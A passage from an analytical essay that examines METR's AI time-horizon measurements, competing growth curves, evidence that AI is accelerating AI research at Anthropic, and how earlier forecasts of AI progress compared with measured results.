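The second row is odd because giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. The logistic formula predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply among the long tasks.

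Errors in task lengths matter because METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest. Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and worked backward to estimate the horizon without any error. This method is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

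Most of the results stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula. The choice of tasks often doubles or halves the estimated horizon. Lowering an estimate from 12 hours to 5 hours and 20 minutes would delay a forecast by only four to eight months.

The correction for errors in task length also slows the trend, because it had little effect on the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which came out six months apart, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months on METR's revised tasks. With Barry's adjusted figure for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 5.4 months. METR's November tasks could have similar errors, since most of their lengths are also estimates.

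### Curves that agree now and diverge later

Even perfect measurements of today's horizon wouldn't show how it will grow. In the following table, the horizon starts at 27 hours. In the first three rows, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes as long as the one before, 10% longer, or 10% less. In the last row, growth immediately returns to the older pace.

| Growth | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
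| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 86 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 83 hours | 220 hours | 1,100 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 90 hours | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months from now on | 49 hours | 89 hours | 290 hours |

After six months, the first three curves differ by less than 10%, much less than the error in a single measurement. After two years, the slowing curve reaches about seven months of full-time work and the accelerating one more than 18 years. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 36 months, because its doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to that total. No task takes a person infinitely long, so the curve would stop describing anything METR could measure before then.

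METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Such a curve looks exponential until growth starts to slow, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but growth may still level off.

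A year later, Epoch AI reached a different result with data from 2023 onward. It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted the rest. For METR's horizons and two other measures, the best predictions came from fitting one exponential or straight-line trend to reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and another to other models. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. This supports Moss's argument that METR's data aren't enough to tell different trajectories apart.

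Part of the acceleration may also come from using task length to measure ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get only slightly harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and the best models' horizons passed through most of that range during 2024. Steady improvement in ability would therefore have looked like a burst of growth that year. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

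Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability*. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or slowing down, we would need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Nobody has such a scale for AI capability. A forecaster can still extrapolate task length in hours, which is what the forecast needs. But the straight line on METR's graph doesn't show that AI capability is growing at a constant rate, so it gives little reason to expect the next doubling to be as easy as the last.

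### Why the faster pace might not last

Any reason to expect more growth has to come from what caused the growth so far. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Over the same few months, companies began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power for each answer. Because these changes happened at the same time, Epoch AI can't say how much each contributed.

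WeirdML V2, the one test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Models may therefore have improved most on tasks where they can use tools, see what went wrong and try again, as they can on METR's tasks.

The computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast because it started small. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% of a company's computing power for training models, and the total grew fourfold a year. If the company raised that share to 50% over two years, the computing power for reinforcement learning would grow 800-fold, compared with 16-fold if the share had stayed the same. After that, the share could at most double, so the company couldn't repeat the increase.

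Total compute may not keep growing as fast either. It has grown about three- to fourfold a year, and continuing at that rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Until 2024, the horizon grew at about the same rate as compute. Since then it has grown much faster, so better training methods must have caused much of the growth, and it is harder to predict when companies will find more such methods.

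The evidence for this account is mixed. In 2025, Greenblatt observed that large increases in reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. Some forecasters expected the slowdown to begin in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no clear sign of it.

A slowdown would matter most for long tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until November 2027 and every seven months after that, it would reach 1,000 hours in December 2028. That is six months later than if the faster trend continued, and a year earlier than if the slowdown began immediately.

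### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI could also speed up the trend by doing more of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

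Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement of the speedup, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

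Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the published part of the data also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If this reading is right, extrapolating the full twofold rate would be too optimistic, because a company can't get the same jump again without another increase in model size.

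Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall rate of AI progress. AI capability grows with more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Improving algorithms takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If work and compute matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same compute takes nine times as much work.

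Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup. Her estimate for today is about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times. As easy ideas run out, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Progress accelerates if AI's help grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and otherwise it slows.

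A tenfold speedup is a lot to infer from these data. Kwa considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, so faster coding helps only up to a limit. If such work took half of researchers' time, even instant coding would at most double their output. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to speed up tasks that used to take at least nine-tenths of their time.

METR's horizon trend can't show whether progress has become twice as fast. For models released since 2023, METR had measured a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months). A twofold acceleration would cut that to a little over two months, and both figures are within the November interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

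Some forecasters have nevertheless changed their dates considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They tried several ways of projecting when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The dates vary with what they extrapolate:

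| Method | Projected date |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If they are right, the length of an occupational task will soon have little effect on when AI can do it. But all these projections start from an acceleration that METR could measure only on well-specified tasks, and much white-collar work isn't well specified.

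### How earlier forecasts turned out

Lifland and colleagues' forecasting record is a reason for caution. Under the most aggressive version of their model three months earlier, a speedup as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance. This is evidence that progress is faster than they expected, but also that the model was unreliable even three months ahead.

Other forecasts have erred in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland and others published one in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. When GPT-5 came out, a reader replying to tdo pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025.

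| Forecast | Predicted | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-progress case considered by Greenblatt | 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| *AI 2027* curve | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November |

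The *AI 2027* curve predicted faster growth in time horizons than has occurred, but Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the same scenario. The accuracy of a scenario's horizon forecast therefore doesn't show whether the rest of the scenario is right.

Cotra's January forecast was mostly a simple extrapolation. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would have put them at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours. By early March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

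The measured 27 hours is about a quarter of the March forecast. That forecast may have been less wrong than it looks, since it was for tasks like METR's old ones and the November tasks are harder. Cotra had also doubted that METR would be able to measure such a long horizon by the end of the year. Still, a single result with a twelvefold uncertainty range had moved the forecast by two doublings, and the older trend came closer to the measured value.

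One good year is weak evidence for any particular growth rate. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 17 hours after a year, and doubling every 3.6 months to about 54. If the 27-hour figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction, as was common on the old tasks, the true horizon could be from 13.5 to 54 hours, a range that includes both. The year is still evidence against the horizon having stopped growing or having reached several hundred hours on tasks of this kind.

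The January forecast also covered only about two doublings. A 1,000-hour task is more than five doublings away, and no forecast that far ahead has yet come true.

### Tasks that take months

METR's old task set had no task longer than 30 hours. The November set has much longer ones, but occupational tasks that take a person months are still longer than anything METR has tested. Agents have completed some software projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Cotra thought in March that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such projects. But a compiler has an exact specification that a programmer can test each part against, while someone who spends six months reorganizing a hospital department has no exact specification and no way to run such tests.

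Cotra also questions whether the time horizon still makes sense for work this long, because longer work tends to be easier to divide. In an eight-hour task such as writing a simple browser game, the parts keep affecting each other, but a month-long project often goes better when a team plans it, writes down how the parts fit together and works on them in parallel. Most years-long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

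If that were entirely true, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, and the usual fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons holds, AI would reach that point in January 2028 on the faster trend or February 2029 on the slower one. Every longer task would then become feasible at about the same time, so the formula's later dates for them would be too late.

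Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller pieces will fully work. People on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole that they never write down, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it, rather than how long one person would need. A year of one person's work that a team could finish in two weeks would then be rated much easier than a year of work that extra people couldn't speed up, such as a mathematician's struggle with a single problem. O\*NET's task statements don't distinguish between these two kinds of work.

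Testing month-long tasks directly would be slow and expensive. At METR's current rates for experts, having four people each complete one 1,000-hour task would cost $800,000 to $1.4 million. Even if all four worked at the same time, they would need about six months. At the November rate, the horizon would more than triple by then.
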